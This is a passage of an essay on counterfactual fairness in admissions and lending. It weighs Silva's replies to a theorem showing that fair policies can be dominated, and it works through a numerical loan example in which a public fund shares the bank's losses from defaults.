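Viviano and Bradic's approach suits health and welfare programmes, where few people would accept worse health for everyone to achieve equality. But it rules out a fairer policy if that policy would leave both groups even slightly worse off, and people who regard fair treatment as a right will reject that priority. If the law requires a particular form of fairness, Viviano and Bradic look for efficient policies only among the lawful ones.

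### Predictions are not decisions

Silva replies to the welfare objection by separating predictions from decisions. On this account, counterfactual fairness restricts the information a predictor may use but doesn't determine what an institution does with the prediction. A college could predict first-year grades fairly, then reserve a minimum number of places for students from poor families. Admissions decisions also affect one another because places are limited, and the original definition was not meant to handle such interactions.

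This is a good answer to anyone who treats the theorem as proof that fair predictions are useless. The theorem concerns complete decision rules, and Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that the literature often blurs the distinction between predictions and decision rules. Silva admits that the abstract of the original paper did too.

The answer has two limits. First, where the conditions for the lottery hold, the same averaging argument applies to any prediction based on the file, so every applicant must receive the same prediction and the college cannot use it to rank them. Second, a decision that uses a fair prediction can still be unfair. Silva suggests that a lender could screen out extreme risks with an ordinary prediction and rank the remaining applicants with a fair one, but someone refused at screening might have passed as a member of another group.

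### What the utilities leave out

Another reply to the theorem is that it assumes too narrow a set of preferences. Each stakeholder's utility is the sum of the values they assign to the files of admitted applicants. Such a sum can represent a preference for graduates or for diversity, but not the view that two people should have the same chance because they differ only in the effects of their group, since that view compares how the policy treats different files. If even one stakeholder holds this view strongly enough, the alternative policy no longer dominates.

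This shows that a dominated policy is not necessarily wrong, but it does not show that fair treatment is worth the loss of graduates and diversity. The theorem is still useful because it shows that this loss exists. Defenders of the lottery would have to explain to members of the target group why they should accept fewer degrees and fewer places for the sake of a principle meant to protect them.

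Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather include preferences such as diversity directly in the utility function and choose the policy with the highest expected utility. This still requires causal knowledge, and someone has to decide how much weight to give diversity. The better policies in their simulation also use separate thresholds for each race, which American colleges can no longer adopt. A counterfactually fair rule with separate thresholds has the same legal problem, but a lottery does not.

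### Who pays when the risk is real

Silva takes the objection about real risk more seriously than the technical ones. A fair prediction does not make the business owner's customers less prejudiced, and a loan that ends in default may leave the owner worse off than a refusal. Silva proposes that institutions share the burden of failure. Governments or charities could cover part of the losses, tax incentives could encourage banks to lend, and universities could offer struggling students a fast transfer to a course better suited to their circumstances.

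Suppose a bank earns $150 on a loan that is repaid and loses $600 on a default, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. The business owner has a 75% chance but would have a 90% chance without the prejudice. If the two groups are equally large, the best counterfactually fair prediction is 82.5%, so the bank lends. It loses an average of $37.50 on each loan to an applicant with a 75% chance. If a public fund paid a quarter of the bank's loss on every default among these loans, the bank would break even on them.

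The fund moves the cost from the bank to taxpayers, who are more plausibly responsible for prejudice in their society than a single lender is. But it protects only the bank. The owner still has a one in four chance of defaulting, and sharing that risk would require helping the owner too, for example through debt relief.
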